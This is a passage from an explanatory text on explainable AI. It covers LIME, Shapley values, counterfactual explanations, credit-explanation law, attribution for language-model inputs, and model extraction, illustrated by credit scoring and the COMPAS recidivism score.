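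Credit files contain many overlapping features. A lender may record mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late as three separate features, and removing any one of them may change the model's output very little. LIME and Shapley values, the two best-known methods, address this by removing features in combination, but they weight the combinations differently.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It has four steps:

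1. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of features changed.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results, and use its coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that solves

argmin_g [ Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g) ], with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

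Here x is the original application and z is an altered copy. The first term measures how far the simple model's outputs are from those of the real model f. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls as that distance grows. Ω is a penalty for complexity, in practice a limit on the number of features. Because the linear model approximates the real one near a single input, some researchers classify LIME as a surrogate method.

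The applicant with two kinds of arrears has four possible copies, one with both kinds, two with only one kind, and one with neither. If all four have equal weight, the best linear model gives each kind of arrears a coefficient of 0.5, so LIME detects the effect that occlusion missed. If the weights are instead 1 for the original, 0.5 for each copy with one change and 0.1 for the copy with two, the coefficients fall to 0.2, because the only approved copy has little weight. The weights, and therefore the explanation, depend on σ, and nothing in the loan model determines which value to choose.

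The copies are chosen at random, so two runs on the same application can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this randomness as one source of uncertainty. Using more copies reduces the variation but requires more queries. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies per explanation.

LIME's early successes were in finding crude errors. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (2023) retells one case, in which a model classified internet posts as being about Christianity or atheism with 92.4% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. Ranking the reasons for a loan refusal requires precise coefficients, whereas finding this kind of error does not.

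### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, proposed a way in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Applied to a model, the features are the participants, and the proceeds are the difference between the output and the baseline output. Features join one at a time in some order, and each receives the change in output that it causes on joining. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders:

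φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that excludes i. |S| is the number of features in S, and n is the total number of features. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have their actual values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

The two kinds of arrears can be added in only two orders. Whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each therefore has a Shapley value of ½, the average of 1 and 0.

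Shapley proved that no other method of division has all four of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the whole difference from the baseline. (For integrated gradients, the same property is called completeness.)
- **Symmetry:** two features that always have the same effect get the same value.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its values are the sums of theirs.

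Shapley values still don't show whether the applicant must clear one debt or both. Suppose a second bank refuses only people who are behind on both the card and the mortgage. Whichever kind of arrears is added last now causes the refusal, so each again has a value of ½. The Shapley values are the same for both banks, even though this applicant must clear both debts to get a loan from the first and only one to get a loan from the second. Occlusion distinguishes the two banks, with attributions of 0 and 0 at the first and 1 and 1 at the second.

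An exact calculation has to cover all 2ⁿ combinations of a model's n features. That is about 10¹⁹⁶ combinations for a model with 652 features, like some of the credit models discussed below.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the idea practical under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if each combination S has the weight

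π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of combinations of that size. With four features, a combination of one or three has a weight of 0.25 and a combination of two has 0.125. Combinations that are nearly empty or nearly complete thus count most. KernelSHAP, the version for arbitrary models, samples combinations and solves this regression.

For a model with n features, the SHAP software samples 2n + 2,048 combinations of features by default, or 3,352 if the model has 652 features. If it fills in the missing features from 100 other applicants each time, explaining one refusal takes about 335,000 runs of the model. That is quick on the lender's own computers but expensive through a paid interface, and the result is only an estimate.

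TreeSHAP avoids sampling for models made of decision trees. It follows each tree's branches and tracks what share of all feature combinations would end up at each leaf. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every added feature. However, TreeSHAP calculates its perturbation result from the structure of the trees, so it needs access to them. An outsider who can only send queries to the model has to use KernelSHAP.

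### What replaces a removed feature

Most models cannot run on an application with missing entries, so "removing" a feature means giving it another value. There are three common ways to choose one:

- A **fixed baseline** uses the same reference applicant every time.
- **Independent sampling** takes the value from randomly chosen applicants, whatever the rest of the application says.
- **Conditional sampling** takes it only from applicants who match on the features that remain.

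The choice can decide which features appear in the explanation. Imagine a town with two districts of equal size, where everyone in the north belongs to one ethnic group and everyone in the south to another. The bank records both facts, but its model uses only the district and outputs 1 for the north and 0 for the south. An applicant from the north has these Shapley values:

| Replacement | Value for district | Value for ethnic group |
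|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (an applicant from the south) | 1 | 0 |
| Independent sampling | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With conditional sampling, knowing the ethnic group is enough to know the district, and therefore the output. So the ethnic group gets half the credit, even though the model never uses it.

The other two methods give it no credit, but they can create impossible applicants. If they replace an applicant's highest card balance of the year and keep the average, the average may exceed the maximum. No such person appeared in the training data, so the model's output for them is a poor guide to how it treats real people. A model's owner can exploit this by building the model to recognise artificial inputs and give innocuous answers.

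Researchers describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) associates the first with independent sampling, usually called the interventional approach, because it credits only features that the model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises both sides. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional approach for almost every purpose, arguing that the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for risk management, arguing that testing a model on unrealistic inputs can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions.

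*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between the interventional and conditional approaches depends on the application. It favours the interventional approach for credit scoring, where applicants want to know which changes would lower the model's estimate of their risk, and the conditional approach for biological research, where researchers use the model only to find out which genes are related to an outcome.

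This is persuasive for a refusal letter, which should describe what the lender's model did. An auditor looking for discrimination has a reason to prefer the conditional values, because a value of 0.25 for ethnic group is a warning that the district may be acting as a proxy. But ethnic group would get the same value if the model used it and ignored the district, so the auditor would still need interventional values to tell the two cases apart.

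### Arguments against Shapley values

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar and colleagues argue that the mathematics of dividing proceeds does not suit the purposes for which people want explanations, whichever replacement is used. Each way of replacing features has faults, and repairing them requires further assumptions, for example about what causes what. Additivity is also hard to justify for a model whose features interact, as the two banks with identical values illustrate. Finally, the values don't tell people what to do, since a large value for card arrears does not mean that clearing them would change the decision.

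Kumar and colleagues still accept the method in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation. The bank's scoring formula used earlier, 2 × income − 3 × debts, is one such case. With a fixed baseline, each value is the exact number of points a feature adds or subtracts, and no interactions are lost.

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are. They show that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values and that relevant features can have Shapley values of zero.

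The bank refuses anyone with card or mortgage arrears. Suppose each kind independently affects half of all applicants. An applicant with only card arrears is certain to be refused, whatever the state of their mortgage. Their clean mortgage record still has a Shapley value of −⅛, because it would lower the chance of refusal if nothing were known about the card. The card arrears have a value of +⅜.

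In this example, the relevant feature at least ranks first. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are yes-or-no functions in which an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that the concept of Shapley values for explainability, and every tool based on it, is "fundamentally flawed".

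The proofs are correct, but they don't support a conclusion that broad. They show that Shapley values can't identify which facts guarantee an output. Shapley values measure a feature's average effect, and a feature can have such an effect without being needed in any set of facts that guarantees the output. The proofs establish that serious misrankings are possible, but not how often they occur in models that people use. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the question of which functions are affected to future research. In practice, a lender that tells an applicant "you were refused because of these facts" is claiming that those facts were sufficient for the refusal, and high Shapley values don't establish that.

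### A test on American credit models

FinRegLab, an American non-profit research centre, worked with Stanford researchers to test how well these methods perform on credit models. Their study, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), covered commercial tools from seven companies and free versions of LIME and SHAP.

The study used credit records of more than 600,000 Americans who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012, about half to train the models and the rest to test them. Each model estimated the probability of a serious default within two years. The two complex models, a neural network and a collection of decision trees, used 652 features. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, used far fewer. Each tool then selected four features as the main reasons for each of 3,000 refusals. An application counted as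 refused if its estimated default risk was above 10%.

Nobody knew which features had actually caused each refusal, so Blattner and colleagues devised two indirect tests of the explanations. In one, they looked for real applicants who closely matched a rejected person on the four features named in the explanation. If the model approved many of these people, something other than the four features must have caused the refusal. In the other, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour where possible and checked whether the model now approved the application.

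| How the four features were chosen | Matching applicants approved, complex models | Approved after the changes, complex models | Matching applicants approved, logistic regression | Approved after the changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

A good choice of features gives a low figure in the first test and a high one in the second. On the complex models, choosing the features with the largest positive SHAP values did much better than chance on both tests, while LIME did barely better than chance. LIME did well on the logistic regression, where it produced more approvals than SHAP. This makes sense, since LIME fits a linear model and logistic regression is nearly linear.

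The comparison is not quite fair to LIME. Two of the three LIME tools ranked features by the size of the coefficient and ignored its sign, so they could list a fact that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. Two of the six SHAP tools also ignored the sign. The published averages imply that, on the complex models, around a fifth of the matching applicants for those two SHAP tools were approved, compared with 4% for the SHAP tools that took the sign into account. Much of LIME's apparent weakness may therefore come from ignoring the sign.

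The two tests also favour different kinds of explanation. People who match on four features tend to match on correlated ones too, so a tool can pass the first test by naming features that are only correlated with the real causes. The second test changes only the named features, so it better reflects how the model works. SHAP with positive values passed both tests. Changing its four features also reduced the estimated risk more than changing the four features most closely correlated with them, which is good evidence that it had found features the complex models used.

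But even these four features explained only a small part of each refusal. Changing them lowered the estimated risk by an average of 4 percentage points. With the most successful tool, improving all four would have led to approval for only 15% of the rejected applicants. When a model uses hundreds of features, its decision can depend on too many of them for any four to explain it fully.

### What change would have reversed the decision

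A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the application that would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because it gives applicants something to act on without making the lender reveal its model. The task is to find the altered application x′ that solves

argmin d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) being an approval

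where d measures how far the altered application is from the real one.

Suppose the bank that scores people by 2 × income − 3 × debts approves anyone with at least 4 points. An applicant who earns $30,000 and has two debts scores 0. The bank would have approved the same applicant with an income of $50,000, with no debts, or with one debt and an income of $35,000. Which of these changes is the smallest depends on how much income counts as equal to one debt in the distance d, so a lender could present whichever change suits it.

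Counterfactuals avoid the ambiguity of Shapley values in the arrears example. The first bank would have to tell the applicant to clear both kinds of arrears, while the second could tell them to clear either. But a counterfactual only shows how the model would treat a different application, and doesn't predict what would happen if the applicant tried to make the proposed change. The change may be impossible, such as becoming younger, or it may cause other changes. As Blattner and colleagues point out, someone who pays down a credit card may do it by taking out a personal loan, which could cancel most of the benefit.

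Blattner and colleagues also asked the companies to propose realistic changes, ideally no more than four, that would get an applicant approved within 12 months. On the logistic regression, the proposals worked for an average of 80% of applicants. The best tool's proposals worked for all of them with four changes each, but 52% of those changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real credit records.

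The average success rate on the complex tree model was 36%. One tool reached 98%, but it needed an average of 235 changes per applicant. A list that long correctly describes what would reverse the decision, but it is useless as advice.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to give people the specific, principal reasons for refusing them credit. Blattner and colleagues explain that the rules prescribe no particular method for finding them, do not require a description of the model, and discourage lists of more than four reasons. Lenders usually translate the model's features into standard phrases such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, reminded lenders that use post-hoc explanation methods to check that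 those methods are accurate.

The rules also let a lender compare a rejected applicant with the average applicant or with people who only just passed. The choice of baseline can change the main reason. Compared with the average applicant, the person with an income of $30,000 and two debts loses more points on debts than on income. If people who only just pass typically earn $50,000 and have two debts, the same person loses 4 points on income and none on debts. Two lenders with the same model could therefore lawfully give this person different main reasons.

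European law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union spelled out this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. The credit agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles her to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

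Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, which a lender can produce by perturbation. An agency cannot refuse simply by citing trade secrets. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests of both sides.

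The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but the court reads that condition broadly. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a 2023 judgment against the German agency SCHUFA established that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further and covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess creditworthiness are high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 86* summarises the provision as a right to clear and meaningful explanations that applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

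Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, its original date. However, in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, which now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. The postponed rules include the provision that classifies a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk yet. The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. In late 2026, the GDPR is the safer basis for a European applicant's request.

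### Removing words and passages from a language model's input

The same methods work on language models, with words, sentences or documents as the features. For example, a bank employee who asks a language model to summarise an applicant's file might want to know which passages led to the statement that the applicant's income is unstable.

*ContextCite: Attributing Model Generation to Context* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a version of LIME. The method removes random selections of sentences from the file and measures how likely the model is to produce the same statement from what is left. It then fits a linear model with one coefficient per sentence, most of them zero. Because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, ContextCite can give useful results for a 100-sentence file with 32 runs, whereas removing the sentences one at a time would take 100.

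ContextCite's coefficients estimate how much the model relied on each sentence, whereas ordinary citations identify sentences that support the statement. These can be different sentences. ContextCite needs the probability the model assigns to a given text, which not every paid interface returns.

A linear model has the same blind spot as the Shapley values of the two banks. If two sentences each say that the applicant changes jobs often, either is enough for the statement about unstable income. If one sentence gives last year's income and another gives this year's, the model may need both. The *interaction* between sentences a and b separates the two cases:

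v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

The value v is 1 when the model makes the statement and 0 when it doesn't. The interaction is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either sentence alone is enough, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 if both are needed.

Testing every interaction is infeasible for long inputs, since 1,000 words form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX: Scaling Feature Interaction Explanations for LLMs*, assumed that only a few interactions matter and used signal-processing techniques to find them. SPEX can handle inputs of about 1,000 features but needs tens of thousands of model runs.

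*ProxySPEX* (2025), by many of the same researchers, reduced the number of runs about tenfold. It relies on the observation that when a group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. It fits a collection of decision trees to the language model's outputs and extracts the important interactions from the trees. It reproduced the model's outputs about 20% more faithfully than methods that score each feature separately. Thousands of runs are still a lot for one answer from a large model, so it will often be sensible to start with ContextCite, which uses 32.

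The replacement problem also arises with text. Deleting a word can leave a sentence that nobody would write, and deleting a passage can change what a later "she" or "this" refers to. The model's output may then change as much because of this damage as because of the missing information.

### The same outputs by different steps

All these methods apply to any model that responds to queries. They show how its output depends on its input, but cannot show the steps in between. For example, one bank's program might combine the two kinds of arrears, a and b, by taking the larger value, and another's by calculating a + b − ab. When a and b are each 0 or 1, both programs always give the same result, so occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals give identical explanations for both, however many queries an auditor sends.

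## Model extraction: a substitute for the COMPAS risk score

Input perturbation explains a model one output at a time. A regulator who wants to know how a lender treats applicants in general would need thousands of such explanations and some way of combining them. Model extraction instead produces a *global surrogate*, a readable model that imitates the opaque one over its whole range of inputs. (LIME's linear model is a local surrogate.)

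Extraction usually relies on querying the model, but recorded outputs can sometimes be used instead. COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its owner keeps the calculation secret, and outsiders had only recorded outputs to work from. Three groups used public records to try to work out what determines the score, and they reached different conclusions about race.

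### Fidelity and size

A surrogate learns from the opaque model's outputs, even where they are wrong. If a bank's model approves someone who later defaults, a good surrogate approves that person too. Researchers measure fidelity as the share of matching outputs on inputs not used in training. When the output is a number, they instead report the typical difference between the two models' outputs.

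A surrogate can have high fidelity and explain nothing. If a bank approves 90% of applicants, for example, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 90%. Many studies therefore use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Applied to refusals, it combines the share of the surrogate's refusals that match the bank's with the share of the bank's refusals that the surrogate reproduces. The surrogate that approves everyone scores 0 because it reproduces none of the bank's refusals.

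A substitute model also has to be larger to match the original more closely. The bank in the earlier example approves anyone for whom 2 × income − 3 × debts is at least 4, with income in tens of thousands of dollars. Suppose equal numbers of applicants have 0, 1, 2 and 3 debts, and their incomes are spread evenly from 0 to $100,000. Applicants then need an income of at least $20,000 with no debts, $35,000 with one, $50,000 with two and $65,000 with three.

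| Tests in the tree | What the tree checks | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income above $42,500 | 85% |
| 3 | More than one debt, then income above $27,500 or $57,500 | 92.5% |
| 7 | The exact number of debts, then the matching income | 100% |

The smallest tree matches the bank's decisions for 85% of applicants but leaves out debts. Someone who relied on it would conclude that debts make no difference, although each debt raises the required income by $15,000. A slightly larger tree fixes this when there are only two features, but with hundreds of features, a tree that reproduces every output may be too large for anyone to follow.

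### Growing a tree by asking for new examples

An ordinary tree-learning program has fewer examples to work with after each split, because the split divides them between two branches. The lowest splits may be based on only a handful of examples. Craven and Shavlik pointed out in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that extraction can avoid this problem, because the opaque model can label as many new examples as the program needs.

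Their algorithm, TREPAN, works as follows:

1. Label the training examples with the network's outputs and start with a single node.
2. Pick the unfinished node n with the highest value of reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node.
3. Generate new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that node, until there are at least 1,000 examples, and have the network label them.
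4. Choose the split that best separates the network's outputs.
5. Close any new branch in which the network almost always gives the same output, then return to step 2 until the tree reaches a size limit.

TREPAN uses the formula in step 2 to find the node where the tree disagrees with the network on the most inputs. A node that receives 40% of the inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them has a value of 0.04. A node that receives 10% and agrees on half of them has a value of 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

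A split can also combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three: late card payments, late mortgage payments, no savings". This reduces the number of splits, but each one takes longer to read.

Craven and Shavlik limited TREPAN's trees to 15 splits each and tested it on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising two kinds of DNA sequence and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. They compared its trees with those that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data.

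| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity | Average splits in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

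The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. On protein coding, the C4.5 tree had 155 splits. But the extracted promoter tree had a fidelity of 85.7%, so it disagreed with its network on about one input in seven.

TREPAN generates each feature's value separately, so it can produce impossible applicants, as independent sampling does for Shapley values. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) reduces this problem by first sorting the training inputs into overlapping clusters. If young applicants with low incomes form one cluster and older applicants with high incomes another, the method draws each new applicant from one of the two, so it rarely mixes their features. It also draws directly from the part of the cluster that satisfies a branch's conditions.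 An older method generated inputs from everywhere and discarded those that didn't fit, which left few for the deepest branches.

To choose a split, their program measures how mixed the opaque model's outputs are at a node:

H = P × (1 − Σ p_y²)

P is the share of all inputs that reach the node, and p_y is the share of those inputs that receive output y. H is 0 when all of a node's inputs receive the same output, and 0.5 × P when they are evenly divided between two outputs. The program picks the split that lowers the total H most.

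On twelve tests, the extracted trees had higher fidelity than trees built by CART, a standard program that used only the original inputs. The gain varied, with F1 scores of 0.957 against 0.945 for one breast cancer model and 0.900 against 0.818 for one prostate cancer model.

Bastani and colleagues also proved that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree converges to the one that unlimited samples would produce. This guarantees consistency but not fidelity, because the tree's size is still limited. In practice, the trees were only partly consistent. Two trees extracted from the same model had the same test at 52% of corresponding nodes with 2,000 samples per split and at 67% with 20,000, compared with 22% and 25% for the older method.

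### What a tree revealed about a diabetes model

Bastani and colleagues tried their method on a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features of patients' records. The extracted tree had 31 nodes, 15 of them tests and 16 final outputs. They asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions using either this tree or a list of if-then rules extracted from the same forest. On a question about which parts of the model mattered for one group of patients, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rules.

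Oddly, the tree also classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had a fungal nail infection or one of several other unrelated complaints. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. Patients without such complaints might not have known that they were at risk. If a hospital used the model to decide who needs preventive care, it could withdraw that care from people who were benefiting from it.

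A ranking of features by influence would have missed this effect. The complaints mattered only within that group, so none was among the forest's 40 most influential features. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the effect was also present in the forest and the patient data, which is much better evidence than finding it in the tree alone. The tree described the forest well, but the forest predicted poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24.

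### COMPAS and ProPublica's regression

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its developer, Northpointe, now trades as Equivant. The system gives defendants separate scores from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing any new crime and their risk of committing a violent one. It draws on a 137-item questionnaire, but Northpointe's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the items measure a person's needs and are not used to calculate risk.

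The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores through a public records request. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes data on more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom ProPublica followed for two years. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe disclosed that the formula includes education and employment but did not disclose how it combines them. TREPAN would require scores for invented defendants, which outsiders could not obtain. The public data also lacked most of the questionnaire answers.

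ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the COMPAS scores, in effect a simple surrogate. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after adjustment for criminal history, age, gender and whether they went on to reoffend. ProPublica also found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely to have been rated high risk, while among those who did, white defendants were more likely to have been rated low risk.

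Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected ProPublica's conclusion that COMPAS was racially biased. The company argued that ProPublica had ignored differences in how often the racial groups reoffend, and ProPublica replied that its regression adjusted for them. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by other researchers, also faulted ProPublica's statistics.

Much of this dispute was about what counts as fair, but what the 45% describes matters more for model extraction. It means that race helps to predict the score when the regression's other features are known. Northpointe's published outline of the violence score contains no term for race, so the difference could come from questions about jobs and education that act as proxies for it. It could also come from the regression modelling another feature, such as age, incorrectly.

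### Comparing the score with what happened

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, trained two readable models on ProPublica's data. The "mimic" model predicted the COMPAS score, and the "outcome" model predicted whether the person reoffended. Both had the form

prediction = h₀ + h₁(age) + h₂(prior offences) + h₃(race) + …

where each h is a curve that the program fits to the data. (For the outcome model, a further formula turns the sum into a probability.) Because both models are sums, a researcher can subtract one age curve from the other and see where COMPAS assigns more risk than the outcomes support. Two decision trees would be much harder to compare.

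Tan and colleagues first checked the method on models whose workings they partly knew. For a simple formula that scores police stops in New York, the mimic model recovered the correct weights of 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other features no weight. For a Chicago police score, they supplied 16 features, although the police said the score used only eight of them. The mimic model gave no importance to the other eight.

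On COMPAS, the two models agreed about prior offences but disagreed about 18- and 19-year-olds, whom COMPAS rated as lower risk than their outcomes suggested. COMPAS also rated African Americans and women as higher risk than their outcomes supported, and white defendants and men as lower. Tan and colleagues caution that the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination. They may also contain errors, since *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an important mistake in how ProPublica put together its two-year data.

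The mimic model's fidelity was poor, with a typical error of about 2 points on the 10-point scale. Guessing the average for everyone would give an error of 2.9 if the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10. More flexible models did no better. Tripling or quadrupling the data would probably not have helped much either, since a model trained on only 1,000 people had an error of 2.1.

Tan and colleagues compared the two models' errors to check whether the data lacked important features. If COMPAS uses a fact that also affects reoffending, such as drug use, and the data omit it, both models should make errors on the same people. The correlation between the errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the three other scores they studied. The correlation for COMPAS is weak, but together with the poor fidelity it suggests that the public data lack something COMPAS uses. The curves for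 age and race may therefore partly reflect missing answers about work or drugs.

### The shape of the age effect

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to isolate the contribution of age to the COMPAS formula instead of imitating the whole formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the violence score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three subscales built from the questionnaire. Only the two age terms can lower the score. A person with no criminal history and no other risk factors, whose first arrest is the current one, should therefore have the lowest score possible at that age. On a plot of scores against age, these people form the lower edge, which traces the contribution of age.

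The edge is a curve, so the formula is not a plain weighted sum, which would give a straight line. The raw violence score, before Northpointe converts it to the 1–10 scale, falls by 0.205 points per year up to about age 22, 0.070 up to 35, 0.040 up to 48 and 0.026 after that. A year therefore counts about eight times as much at 20 as at 50.

ProPublica's regression grouped people into three broad age ranges. The curve gives a 19-year-old a score 0.71 points higher than a 24-year-old with the same record. A regression that puts both in one group can't attribute that difference to age. Black defendants in Broward County were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants, so the regression's estimate for race could have included some of the effect of age.

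Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the general score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race lowered the error only from 0.573 to 0.562 in a linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 in the most accurate model. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

They make a good case that ProPublica's 45% is unreliable, but their own conclusion is less secure because a small change in error can hide a noticeable difference between groups. If two groups of equal size differ by 0.22 points on average, leaving out group membership raises an error of 0.562 only to about 0.573. Yet before the age of 33, a difference of 0.22 points on the general score corresponds to roughly four years of age. The age objection also doesn't apply to Tan and colleagues, who let the age curve take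 any shape and still found a difference by race.

Rudin and colleagues also object that missing questionnaire answers can distort any of that study's curves. But they had none of the 22 items on work, education and substance abuse either, and they acknowledge that only COMPAS's designers could verify their hypotheses.

Northpointe's reply appears in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020). The company said the formula in its guide was an informal description and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that the score does transform age. Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the score's dependence on criminal history, which they had called weak, became somewhat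 clearer.

The disparity in error rates needs a separate explanation, because it doesn't depend on the regression. In a preprint of their paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false alarm rate was about 10% higher for African Americans than for white defendants, and its rate of missed reoffenders was about 10% higher for white defendants. COMPAS had larger gaps, but a rule that ignores race can produce the same pattern if one group is younger.

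Northpointe describes COMPAS as a logistic regression on a small set of transformed features. If that is accurate, the formula could probably fit on a page, and people argued about it for years because it was secret, not because it was complex. The surrogates apply only to Broward County, because Northpointe adjusts the 1–10 scores to the local population. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study of a jail in New Mexico, recommends continually rechecking such tools because institutions and their populations change.

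### Can an inaccurate copy explain anything?

Rudin had argued against surrogates in general in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). A surrogate that matched the original on every input could replace it. Any other surrogate gives a different output from the original for some inputs, and it may use different features even where the outputs agree, like the tree that ignored debts. Rudin therefore wants readable models wherever the stakes are high.

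Simple models based on age and past crimes predict reoffending about as accurately as complex ones. One simple model predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin and colleagues don't recommend using it, but anyone can see what it does and criticise it. By contrast, a prisoner who was denied parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form could not show that the mistake had changed his score, and a surrogate with a typical error of 2 points would not have helped him do so.

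The philosophers Will Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), and Andrés Páez defend surrogates by comparing them to idealised models in science. Physicists, for example, model gases as if molecules had no size and didn't attract one another. Both assumptions are false, yet the model helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. On this view, a surrogate can also provide understanding by leaving out details that would obscure the main pattern.

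This reply defeats the claim that a surrogate explains nothing because some of its outputs are wrong, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate is a good idealisation. Physicists know that the simple gas model fails at high pressure and which of its assumptions causes the failure. The user of a surrogate needs similar knowledge, at least about the question at hand. The diabetes study provided it by checking the strange pattern in the forest itself, but nobody could check the COMPAS surrogates in that way.

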